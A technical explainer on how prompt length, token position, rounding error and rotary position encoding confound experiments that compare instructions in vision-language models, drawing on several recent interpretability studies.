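# How prompt length, token position and wording distort experiments that compare instructions

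## What does an instruction contrast measure, and how does it yield a layer?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text and answers in text. The instruction in the text determines the task, such as describing a photograph, reading a chart or counting objects. An *instruction contrast* is an experiment on how the instruction affects the network's processing. Researchers give a model the same image under two instructions, record the network's internal states in both runs, and compare them. The network processes its input in a stack of layers, so they can compare the states at every layer and summarize the result as one number, the *onset layer*. This is the first layer at which, by a chosen measure, the task has changed the representation.

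However, two instructions with different tasks may also differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation, and any of these *surface differences* can change the internal states too.

The example used throughout is based on *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, in which Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) showed models simple pictures of colored shapes with the instructions "Focus on the shape of each object in the image." (the shape prompt) and "Focus on the color of each object in the image." (the color prompt). In this example, the picture contains a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. A third instruction, the long color prompt, is invented for comparison: "Please look closely at the picture and pay attention to the color that every single object in it has." It sets the same task as the color prompt, but in 19 words instead of 10.

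### From the picture to a hidden state

I use Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one of the two models that Song and colleagues studied, as an example because the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) gives its dimensions. The model cuts a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 32 × 32 = 1,024 square patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A 32-layer vision encoder turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings. A small network called the projector then combines each group of four neighboring patches into one vector of 3,584 numbers, the format the language model uses. The resulting 256 vectors are called *image tokens*.

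Neither the encoder nor the projector receives the instruction, so the 256 vectors are the same under the shape prompt, the color prompt and the long color prompt. Any difference between prompts at these tokens must arise after the projector.

A tokenizer splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table maps each token to a vector of 3,584 numbers. The language model receives the image and text tokens as a single sequence, which also includes fixed text such as a system message and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

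The language model in this example has 28 layers. Each layer takes the vector of every token, computes an update and adds it on. The running total after a given layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer (the literature also speaks of the residual stream). Within a layer, tokens exchange information only in the attention step, which Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, write as

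Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V.

Every token has a query, a key and a value vector, which form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the number of entries in each key. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key determines how much weight i gives to j. The softmax makes these weights add up to one, and token i receives the weighted sum of the values. *Rotary position encoding* adds information about word order by rotating each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position in the sequence.

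M is the *causal mask*. It is zero where token j is token i itself or comes before it, and minus infinity where j comes later, which gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero. A token can therefore draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the order of the input matters a great deal. In image-first order, the instruction comes too late to affect the image tokens, and Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured a difference of exactly zero there in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. In instruction-first order, every image token can draw on the whole instruction.

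### Two places to read, three ways to compare

Researchers mainly read hidden states either at the image tokens (all of them or those that cover a particular object) or at the final prompt token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. Song and colleagues used the image tokens, with the instruction placed before the image. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, used the final prompt token. A change at the image tokens is a change in how the model represents the picture, while a change at the final token may only be preparation for a different answer and can occur even when the hidden states at the image tokens stay the same.

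The simplest way to compare two prompts is to measure the *distance* between the hidden states they produce for the same picture. At each layer, the squared length of the difference between the two states is divided by the squared length of the states, so that layers with large and small vectors become comparable. Cheng and Kriegeskorte plotted a normalized squared distance like this for three text-only and three vision-language models, using pairs of questions about different attributes of the same stimulus. It was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers and rose almost continuously to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. They did not use this curve to identify an onset layer. Doing so would require a threshold, and because the curve climbs steadily, the choice of threshold alone would determine the layer. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 would move the apparent start of the task from near the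 bottom of the network to near the top.

Researchers can also train a *probe* instead of measuring distance. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from the hidden states of one layer. Researchers train a new one for each layer. Song and colleagues asked questions such as which shape lies left of the green square, and trained probes to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question referred to that object. Accuracy started near 50 percent, which is chance, and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they replaced the question with an empty string or a caption listing the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

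A probe trained to predict whether the shape or the color prompt was used could succeed by detecting any trace of the word "color", whether or not the model uses that word. The probe of Song and colleagues is less likely to succeed this way, because two objects in the same picture, under the same text, have different labels.

The logit lens is similar to a probe but needs no training. It passes each layer's hidden state through the model's own output table to see which words that state would favor. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) studied how mentions of brain scans shift the clinical predictions of vision-language models. It used the logit lens to place the onset of the diagnostic label at about layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, and therefore took the activations for its next step from the layer just before.

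Distances and probes show that something is present, but not that the model uses it. *Activation patching* tests for use by saving a hidden state from one run, writing it over the corresponding state in another run, and letting the second run continue. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Denoising puts states from the clean run into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behavior, while noising puts states from the corrupted run into the clean run to find which ones break it. The same logic applies to an instruction contrast, although neither run is corrupted. Cheng and Kriegeskorte, for example, took the final-token state under the second prompt, inserted it at a single layer while the first prompt remained in the context, and checked whether the output now answered the second question.

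Patching rarely gives a clear starting point either. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared input orders instead of instructions, patching states from image-first runs into question-first runs of the same example. This improved accuracy only in a narrow band of middle layers. Patching image tokens in an instruction contrast would plausibly produce a similar band. In early layers, the two runs hardly differ, so the swap changes little. By the late layers, the final token has already collected the relevant image information, so the swap comes too late. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change the conclusions, at least in text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

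### Turning a curve into a layer

All three measures produce a curve with one value m(ℓ) for each layer ℓ. The onset layer is the smallest ℓ for which m(ℓ) reaches a threshold τ. Often the next layer or two must also reach τ, so that a single value that reaches it by chance does not count.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, give such a rule for text-only models. Their probes predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question will disagree. Each probe is scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The onset is the first depth where the AUROC is at least 0.65 both at that depth and 5 percent of the network later. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which probes how vision-language models represent diagrams,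 is much more lenient and counts a probe as successful once its accuracy exceeds chance. An uninformative probe will score slightly above chance on a finite test set about half the time, so an onset based on that criterion alone would come out too early.

The measured onset also depends on how closely the sampled layers are spaced. Ghosh and colleagues first sampled five depths, so the onset could only be 25, 50 or 75 percent. With this spacing, the onset was on average 13.6 percentage points earlier for factual questions than for reasoning problems. With 21 depths, the gap was 21.3 points, though this average also included two more combinations of model and task that had since qualified.

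Their more troubling result is that in 12 of 24 cases, the probe at the onset layer did no better than a classifier that saw no hidden states and only weighted the words of the question. This happened in 9 of the 11 cases with factual questions, and most of those had an apparent onset at 5 percent depth, in the first or second layer. The probe had crossed its threshold, but nothing shows that the network had done more by that layer than encode which words were in the question.

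### What a raw difference mixes together

The same concern applies to any comparison of two prompts. We can compare the three instructions from the running example in pairs, placing the instruction before the image and assuming that the tokenizer encodes "shape" and "color" as one token each.

| | Shape and color | Color and long color | Shape and long color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | differs | same | differs |
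| Words mentioned | one differs | most differ | most differ |
| Token count | same | differs | differs |
| Position of the image | same | differs | differs |
| Rounding error | same, if the hardware adds in the same order | can differ | can differ |

Comparing the shape prompt with the long color prompt gives one number per layer, and all five rows contribute to it. The number doesn't show how much each row contributed. Subtracting the second column from the third can't reliably separate the contributions, because they pass through the same nonlinear layers and need not add up.

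Even the first column, which looks clean, does not separate the task from the word, because the word that differs also sets the task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) shows how little the size of a change reveals in such a case. The study took two robot-control models that contain a vision-language model, π0 and π0.5, replaced the name of the requested object with the name of another object in view, and measured the change in the keys and values of the image tokens. In π0.5 the change fell mostly on the two named objects, whose keys moved 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those of the rest of the image. In π0 the keys of the named objects moved only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much as the rest. The new word changed the image tokens in both models, but in π0 the change was concentrated outside the named objects.

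Rounding error also belongs on the list because it is comparable in size to some of the effects in question. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that computers store numbers with finite precision, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Graphics processors choose the order of addition partly based on the dimensions of the input. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models on identical text-only inputs, changing only the number of examples in a batch. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the hidden states at the last prompt token changed by about 1 percent in two 8-billion-parameter models and by half a percent in a smaller one. The square of 1 percent is 0.0001, which is also the lower end of the early-layer distances that Cheng and Kriegeskorte found between different prompts. The comparison is rough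 because the two studies differ in setup, but an early-layer distance of that size is weak evidence of any effect.

Unequal prompt length alone can cause this error. Zhang and colleagues placed the image before the request in Qwen3-VL, and at one point they saw the image tokens shift when they removed the request. The shift grew with depth. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the request could not have influenced the image tokens. The shift disappeared once they padded all prompts to the same length.

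### Why the first difference is not the onset

One might still hope to avoid thresholds by asking for the first layer with any difference at all, beyond rounding. In instruction-first order the answer is always the first layer, and one can see this from the attention formula. Let t be the position of the word that differs. On entering the first layer, all other tokens have the same vectors under the shape prompt as under the color prompt, hence the same values v. If a and b are the attention weights of some image token under the two prompts, the difference in what it receives is

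a(t)·v("shape") − b(t)·v("color") + Σ (a(j) − b(j))·v(j),

where the sum runs over all other positions j up to the image token itself. The first two terms come from the swapped word. The sum is there because weights add up to one, so a little more attention to "shape" than to "color" leaves a little less for everything else. Barring a coincidence the result is not zero, and every image token has changed after one layer. But the argument never used the fact that the two words set different tasks. It works equally well for the color prompt and the long color prompt, or for two prompts that differ by a comma. The final prompt token is in the same position under either order, since the instruction always precedes it.

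A meaningful onset therefore needs a criterion tied to the task. Song and colleagues constructed one for shape and color. Using 1,000 images without any text, they computed a direction for each color and shape. The direction for "red", for example, is the average state of all red objects minus the average over all objects. They then measured how far an object's image tokens extend along the directions for its own color and shape. When they switched from the color prompt to the shape prompt, the shape component rose and the color component fell. The components for colors and shapes absent from the picture, which served as a control, changed comparatively little. A longer rewording of the color prompt should leave this measure roughly unchanged. If it shifted the measure as much as the shape prompt does, the measure would reflect how the prompt is written rather than the task.

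Such a criterion misses task effects in directions it doesn't measure, and noise in the curve can shift the crossing point. Song and colleagues got different depths from different measures on the same kind of question. The probe could identify the object being asked about several layers before that object's color and shape components grew. They interpret this as two stages of processing, first selection and then sharpening, which may well be right, although two measures with different sensitivity could also produce a lag. Even a single measure can give different depths for different properties. When they asked directly for the shape or color of a lone object, images of the same shape had moved closer together under the shape question by layer 16, among the layers they displayed. The corresponding effect for color was weaker and showed only by layers 25 and 28.

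## Can the instruction reach the image tokens at all?

The image tokens can have an onset layer only if the instruction can change them. In most vision-language models, that requires the instruction to come before the image.

### Why later text leaves the image tokens unchanged

In image-first order, the running example has a fixed system message, then the 256 image tokens, then either the shape prompt or the color prompt. The image tokens enter the first layer identical in both runs. Because of the causal mask, each one receives a weighted sum over only the system message and the image tokens up to its own position, which are the same under both prompts. The layer's other operations work on each token separately. So the image tokens also leave the first layer identical, and the same holds for every later layer through the 28th.

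Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, call this property prefix invariance. If two inputs match up to some position, their hidden states must match up to that position at every layer. In an ordinary model with the image placed before the instruction, there is therefore no onset layer at the image tokens, and anyone who finds one has measured something other than the task.

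When the text comes before the image, it changes the image tokens from the first layer on. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured the change by comparing image-token states with those for the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.86 with the question before the image and 0.91 with the question after it. In the patches most affected by putting the question first, similarity fell to 0.62.

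The similarity is below 1, which Abhinandan and colleagues attribute to the system message that precedes the image in the full prompt but is missing from the baseline. Image tokens can also differ in an instruction contrast if anything ahead of the image differs between the runs. The researchers also tried a prompt with the question both before and after the image. Its image tokens matched those of the question-first prompt with a similarity of 1.000, because the mask prevents the second copy from affecting the image tokens that come before it.

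Liu and colleagues found that placing suitable text before the image improved the image representations on three tasks, including finding the object that a phrase describes.

### Designs that open another path

Some models use an attention mask that lets image tokens attend to later text. In *Seeing is Understanding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set M to zero where token j is token i or comes before it, and also where i is an image token and j belongs to the question. Every image token can then draw on the whole question. They introduce this mask during fine-tuning on questions and answers, and report an average improvement of 6.2 percent over 12 benchmarks with three language models. In such a model, it makes sense to compare instructions at the image tokens whether the instruction comes before or after the image.

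A mask can also let image tokens attend to one another in both directions while still hiding later text from them. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a mask, and Gemma 3 also has two-way attention within an image. Each image token then depends on the whole picture rather than only on the patches before it. The picture is the same under both prompts, so the image tokens' representations still don't vary with the instruction.

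The instruction could also affect the image tokens before the language model starts, if the vision encoder takes text as a second input or the connector between encoder and language model uses the instruction to select image features. Either design would produce different image tokens for the shape prompt and the color prompt, whether the prompt comes before or after the image. Models with cross-attention instead keep the image features outside the token sequence and let the text tokens query them. If no layer adds text information to these features, they stay the same whatever the instruction says and wherever it appears.

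A model with a correct attention mask can still pass information from later tokens to earlier ones, because the error may be elsewhere in the code. Kim, Hong and colleagues found this in the released code of two text-only models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both models combine attention with layers that process text in chunks, and the error was in the step that connects the chunks. It appeared only when the input was longer than one chunk, which is 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, so a test with a short prompt would have missed it.

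### A comparison that should give exactly zero

One can test this directly by giving a model the same image with two different texts after it and subtracting one set of image-token states from the other at each layer. Zhang and colleagues did so at layers 4, 11, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-VL 8B and layers 3, 7, 15 and 23 of SmolVLM2 2.2B. Every image appeared with its real request, with a fixed placeholder, and with a request taken from another example. Padding kept the total length the same in all three conditions.

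When Zhang and colleagues put the image before the request, the largest difference in the image tokens was exactly 0.0 in both models, at every depth and on every dataset. The same replacements changed the deep image-token states by up to 155.7 when the request came first. At the shallowest depth, where the change was smallest, the maximum was still between 0.8 and 1.1 in SmolVLM2 and between 1.1 and 2.8 in Qwen3-VL, depending on the dataset and the replacement.

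The 155.7 is a maximum in raw units, so it gives little indication of how strongly a request typically affects the image, but it serves as a positive control. A program that accidentally read the same stored states twice would also report a perfect zero, and the reversed order shows that this program could detect a change. Kim, Hong and colleagues likewise accept a model as clean only if their test also finds faults they deliberately inserted into that model. The test identified the right layer in all 192 such trials, while inspecting the attention masks found none of the faults.

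This is the easiest first test to run on an instruction contrast because it needs only two forward passes and no labels or training. Kim, Hong and colleagues ran it on a model with 135 million parameters in at most half a second, without a GPU. It also avoids the threshold problem that affects every onset layer, because the correct result is known in advance to be zero.

### How prompt length imitated an effect of the request

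Zhang and colleagues did not get zero at first, and the supplement to their paper describes how they found out why. Two of their programs produced image-token states that differed by up to 370 in raw units for the same examples. They suspected that the other examples in the batch were affecting the states, so they processed 64 examples alone and with three different sets of neighbors, and the states were identical to the last bit.

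The actual cause was a bug in one program, which collected the states in one order and reshaped the list as if it were in another. As a result, almost every row held a state from the wrong example and the wrong layer. The cosine similarity between the mismatched states was still above 0.99, so checking the files with cosine similarity would not have revealed the error.

With this repaired, SmolVLM2 gave the expected zero, but Qwen3-VL did not. Replacing the request with the placeholder changed Qwen3-VL's image tokens by 0.0175 at the first measured layer, and the change grew with depth to 4.98 at the last. This looked like an architectural difference, with the request reaching the image tokens in Qwen3-VL but not in SmolVLM2. The steady growth made this more convincing, because we would expect a similar pattern from information spreading through a network.

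But the request and the placeholder also differed in length. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the placeholder, added neutral filler until it was as long as the request, and measured again. At the deepest layer, removing the request had moved the image tokens by 2.06. The lengthened placeholder, which contained no request at all, moved them by 2.60. (The supplement does not state the baseline for the second number. The reasoning only works if it is the placeholder without filler, so that length is all that differs.)

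They found the same length effect in data they already had. Some examples shared an image but had requests of different lengths, and their image tokens differed by up to 3.49 on one dataset and 3.78 on another. Removing the request had changed the image tokens by 4.98 and 5.19 on these datasets. The exact zero at equal lengths rules out a real influence of the request on top of the length effect, which these figures alone could not do. The program now stops if the lengths don't match.

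### Why length changes the arithmetic

Rounding error depends on the order of addition, which on graphics processors depends partly on the size of the input. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small deviations spread through the layers. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces the order to specific lines of code, where the batch size determines how many parts the processor splits an attention sum into. Both papers are about changes in the batch. The padded length of a prompt is another dimension of the same arrays, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their artifact to its effect on the order of addition.

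*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports the closest parallel in a text-only setting. The study ran 60 patient messages through Gemma 3 12B, once with multiple-choice options after the message and once without. The two prompts are the same up to the last token of the message, so the hidden states there should have been identical. They differed by a median of 0.28 percent and at most 0.90 percent, which the study attributes to rounding. When a second model trained to describe hidden states in words was given these states, its descriptions agreed in meaning, but only 17 of the 60 pairs were identical word for word.

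Caching can also change a model's output. Language models usually cache the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared caches for the same text, built either token by token or in a single pass. In bfloat16, the caches differed by a median of 1.2 percent, and 166 of 200 continuations changed. In 32-bit precision, the caches still differed by about 0.0004 percent, but no continuations changed. An experiment that uses a cache for one instruction and recomputes everything for the other can therefore produce a difference that the instructions did not cause.

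| Study | What changed | Precision | Median relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* | text after the compared token | bfloat16 | 0.28% |
| Khatri | batch size | bfloat16 | 0.5 to 1.3% |
| Khatri | batch size | float16 | 0.13 to 0.17% |
| Khatri | batch size | 32-bit | zero in two models, 0.00005% in a third |
| *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* | how the cache was built | bfloat16 | 1.2% |
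| *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* | how the cache was built | 32-bit | 0.0004% |

All of these results are text-only. For Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues compared two prompts that shared a photograph but made different requests. When the image came first, the relative distance between the two prompts' image tokens was 0.014 percent at layer 4 and 0.3 percent at layer 35. These differences can only be numerical error, because the causal mask stops image tokens from attending to the request that follows them. At the final prompt token, which does depend on the request, the distances were 5.5 and 75 percent.

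These errors are small, but their size can vary with depth. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared text-only runs with and without a cache in float16. Models in which several attention heads share keys and values diverged sharply at the first layer, whereas in Gemma the error built up evenly across all layers. An onset rule with a low enough threshold would place the "task" at layer 1 in the first case and deeper in the second, although the text never changed. Growth with depth doesn't distinguish a real effect from noise either. In Khatri's experiments, rounding error in the deeper layers was typically only 1.6 times as large as near the bottom, but in Qwen3-VL the relative distance between image tokens grew about twentyfold.

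A clean result in one model also doesn't carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues describe SmolVLM2 as less sensitive to padded length, but this doesn't explain the observation. Khatri argues that such invariance is specific to a particular combination of programs and array sizes. That would also explain why changing the batch left every bit unchanged in one study but changed hidden states by 1 percent in the other.

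### What a non-zero result means

If the image tokens' states differ between instructions even though the image comes first, prompt length is the first thing to check. The test is to repeat the comparison with equal prompt lengths, the same batch size, no cache and, if memory allows, 32-bit precision. If the difference disappears or shrinks to a few millionths of the state vector's norm, it was due to rounding.

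Padding can also change the input itself. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) separates this effect from rounding in text classifiers. Its GPT-2 classifiers were padded on the left and counted positions from the start of the padded array, so more padding shifted the position of every real word. This changed the predicted label in about a fifth of the comparisons. Padding changed no labels in a left-padded Qwen3 model with rotary position encoding. In an image-first prompt, filler after the image does not change the positions of the image tokens, but padding before the image may.

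If neither length nor position explains the difference, and the states are matched to the right examples, the text probably does have a path to the image tokens. The first layer where the states differ shows where to look in the code. Doubtful cases can be tested by making larger changes to the later text, as Kim, Hong and colleagues did. They found that a real leak grew with the size of the change, while numerical noise stayed flat.

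Passing the test shows that the recording code works and that the numerical settings add no error of their own at those lengths. It does not validate the results of an instruction-first experiment, where the image tokens are supposed to differ and no theory predicts by how much. Part of the test still works in instruction-first order. The system message precedes the instruction, so its hidden states must be identical under both prompts, and a difference there would indicate a rounding problem.

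### Which order models know, and what the other order costs

In an ordinary model, the instruction can reach the image tokens only if it comes first, and this order is less common in training for most models. Wang and colleagues describe image-first order as the convention in both stages of training for most open and proprietary models. Abhinandan and colleagues report that most model cards, the documentation published with a model, also recommend putting the image first. Neither group counted how often people use each order. A model can be trained on both orders, but Wang and colleagues found that this doubles the training time of each stage.

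Putting the question before the image, the unfamiliar order, can greatly reduce accuracy. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* compared both orders in three models on three benchmarks, and image-first was better in all nine cases, by 6 to 26 percentage points. The largest gap was for InternVL2 8B on MMStar, a multiple-choice test filtered for questions that require the image. Accuracy was 61.6 percent with the image first and 35.5 percent with the question first. The same model scored 29.2 percent with no image at all, so it gained little from the image when the question came first. Reasoning before the answer narrows the gap but does not close it. On MMStar, the gap for Qwen3-VL 8B was 19 points without reasoning and 7 points in the version that reasons first.

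Abhinandan and colleagues found a similar loss in four of five models. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study and the only one with two-way attention within images, so either property could be the reason. The researchers trace the loss to the end of the prompt rather than to the image. In question-first order, hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the position where the answer begins, and that position attends little to the question. They tested this in Qwen3-VL 8B by blocking attention from the answer position to the question. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the question came last and did not fall when it came first.

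In experiments that compare instructions, a model given the instruction first may register it at the image tokens and then fail to carry it out. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which Song and colleagues used, answered every question correctly in 27.7 percent of NaturalBench's question groups when the question came last, but in only 10.2 percent when it came first. Song and colleagues' task, naming colored shapes, is much easier than NaturalBench, so the loss in their experiment may have been far smaller. Still, a study that puts the instruction first should report whether the model did the task.

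Repeating the instruction after the image can recover some or nearly all of the performance lost when the instruction comes only before it. The second copy leaves the image tokens unchanged, as the cosine similarity of 1.000 showed, so researchers can study the same states while the model answers better. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the repetition raised the NaturalBench score from 27.0 to 35.0 percent, nearly matching the image-first score of 35.1. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it recovered only part of the loss.

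## What does a longer instruction do to the position codes of the image?

When the instruction comes before the image, its length determines where the image begins in the sequence. Every image token therefore gets a higher position number under the long color prompt than under the color prompt. How much this changes the hidden states depends on how the model encodes position.

### Why rotary encoding responds only to distance

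Rotary position encoding splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane. Take one pair from a query, with length r and angle α, and the matching pair from a key, with length s and angle β. If the query's token is at position m and the key's token at position n, the model rotates the first arrow by mθ and the second by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle. Rotation does not change the lengths, and the dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

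r·s·cos((α + mθ) − (β + nθ)) = r·s·cos(α − β + (m − n)θ).

The result depends on the positions only through m − n, so moving both tokens back by the same number of places doesn't change it. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the same derivation in complex numbers and extends it to longer vectors by adding up the pairs.

An attention step runs several such computations side by side, in what the literature calls heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, a head's queries and keys have 128 numbers each, or 64 pairs. Pair p rotates by

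θ(p) = b^(−2p/128)

radians per position, where p runs from 0 to 63 and b is a constant, the base. The usual textbook value, for example in *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026), is 10,000. Pair 0 then turns by one radian per position, while pair 63 needs about 54,000 positions for a full turn.

### Which distances grow

Suppose the system message takes up indices 0 to 20 and the color prompt, including its full stop, takes up 21 to 31. The image then starts at index 32, assuming one token per word and ignoring the markers around the image. Adding eight words to the prompt moves the start of the image to 40, whether they come at the beginning ("Please look closely at this picture and then focus on the color of each object in the image.") or at the end ("Focus on the color of each object in the image as carefully as you can before you answer.").

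| Distance from an image token to | Extra words at the beginning | Extra words at the end |
|---|---|---|
| other image tokens | same | same |
| the start token and system message | 8 more | 8 more |
| the word "color" | same | 8 more |
| text after the image | same | same |

When a distance grows by 8, the angle in pair p changes by 8·θ(p). With a base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by 8 radians, or a full circle plus 98 degrees, and the slowest by about 0.0009 radians. The change exceeds 0.1 radians in 31 of the 64 pairs. In the other 33, a pair's contribution to the score can change by at most a tenth of its maximum.

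The model rotates queries and keys but not values. In the first layer, the shift therefore changes how much attention an image token gives to the system message, but not the values it receives from it. If the image tokens attended only to one another, the shift would have no effect beyond small rounding differences, which may arise because the computer multiplies differently rotated numbers. In practice they also attend to the text before them, and the model applies the rotation again in every layer, so the shift can change their states throughout the network. The extra words also take up some of the attention, which is a separate effect.

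Some of the models discussed here use a base other than the textbook 10,000. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that the pairs that encode an image token's column in Qwen2.5-VL turn by at most 0.000178 radians per index. Pair 40 turns at this speed if the base is 1,000,000, because 1,000,000^(−80/128) ≈ 0.000178. With a base of 10,000, only the last four pairs would be that slow, which is implausibly few for one of the image's two dimensions. InternVL3 also mostly builds on Qwen2.5 language models, so its base is probably 1,000,000 too.

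With the larger base, a shift of 8 positions turns the fastest pair by 8 radians, as before, but the slowest by only 0.00001. It turns 21 pairs by more than 0.1 radians, compared with 31 for the smaller base, so a larger base makes attention somewhat less sensitive to a longer instruction.

### How three models number an image

Qwen2.5-VL gives every token three position indices, for time, height and width, and rotates each pair of numbers in the token's query and key vectors according to one of them. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, all three indices are equal for a text token, so text works as it does in ordinary rotary encoding. In a still image, the time index is constant and the other two follow the token's row and column.

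The 256 image tokens in the running example form a grid of 16 by 16. The token in row r and column c, counting from zero, gets the indices (32, 32 + r, 32 + c). The text after the image continues at 48, so the image uses up 16 indices rather than 256. With eight extra words in front, the same token gets (40, 40 + r, 40 + c). All three indices grow by 8, so relative to the system message, every pair turns by the same additional angle as it would with a single index. Numbering along three axes changes the distances within the image, but a longer instruction leaves those distances unchanged under either scheme.

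A longer instruction does affect how words and patches relate. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that grid coordinates make the attention between text and image depend on a patch's place in the grid. This could help a model link words to regions, or it could introduce spatial preferences unrelated to the question.

In Qwen2.5-VL, each axis has its own block of pairs, and width has the slowest pairs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) attributes poor results on long videos to this division. Qwen3-VL therefore interleaves the axes so that each one has both fast and slow pairs. For videos, Qwen2.5-VL bases the time index on actual time, while Qwen3-VL writes the time as text before each group of frames, which adds text tokens between the groups.

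In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a single position index that grows by 1 for each text token and by δ for each image token. During training, they drew δ at random for each image from 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. An image of 256 tokens takes up 256 indices at δ = 1 but only one at δ = 1/256. Cui and colleagues note that the released code uses δ = 1. Whatever the value of δ, eight extra text tokens before the image raise the index of every image token by 8.

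### Models that add position to the input

Some older language models, such as the OPT models used in some versions of BLIP-2, use learned absolute positions instead. They store one vector for each index. *V2PE* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this type of encoding adds that vector to the token's own vector. An image token x at index 32 enters the first layer as x + e(32), where e(32) is the stored vector. If eight words push it to index 40, it enters as x + e(40).

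The difference e(40) − e(32) is present before any attention. Attention scores within the image are also no longer guaranteed to depend only on distance, because they now depend on the stored vectors, which need not reflect distance. A curve of differences between two such prompts would start above zero at the input, and a lenient threshold could place the onset before the first layer. BLIP-2 normally puts the image first, so the problem arises only when researchers move text in front of it.

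Image classifiers give a rough idea of how much a model can rely on such vectors. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), setting the learned position vectors to zero or permuting them reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from around 80 percent to between 23 and 40 percent. Both edits are far more drastic than a shift by eight places, and none of these classifiers contains a language model.

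### What happens when only the indices change

Cui and colleagues mirrored the width indices of the image tokens inside the language model, so that the leftmost column got the index of the rightmost, without changing the picture itself. They scored left–right questions that a model had answered correctly for both the picture and its mirror image. In Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, the edit changed at most 2.8 percent of the answers. Mirroring the width positions inside the vision encoder instead changed 83 to 96 percent. These models apparently get left–right information mainly from the encoder, whose output does not depend on the instruction.

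Cui and colleagues warn that their test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because its width pairs rotate so slowly. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. The result for InternVL3 2B is more informative because the angles changed by 0.32 radians on average, yet only 2.5 percent of the answers changed. The indices can still affect this model's answers. After the researchers removed the width positions from the encoder, the same edit flipped about a fifth of the 44 answers that still followed the image.

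In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made harsher edits, either shuffling the image tokens' position indices or giving them all the same value. The questions in What'sUp and COCO-QA cover spatial relations, and those in VG Attribution cover properties of objects. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Indices of the image tokens | What'sUp | COCO-QA | VG Attribution |
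|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | normal | 86.7 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | shuffled on all axes | 81.2 | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | all zero | 90.5 | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | normal | 98.7 | 86.6 | 94.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | all equal to the first | 97.8 | 69.5 | 96.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | all equal to the last | 0.0 | 41.9 | 85.5 |

(The caption of their table describes these rows as edits to text tokens, while their discussion speaks of visual tokens. The discussion is more plausible, since a model could hardly score 97.8 percent after losing the word order of the question.)

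The last two rows come closest to isolating a shift. In both, all image tokens share one index, so the distances within the image are zero. Only the distance between image and text differs, yet accuracy on What'sUp is 97.8 percent with one index and zero with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the model that scored zero had probably stopped giving usable answers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the last index has a special role because LLaVA-OneVision places a thumbnail of the whole image there. The two indices are also at least as far apart as the image is long, a much larger shift than a few extra words produce.

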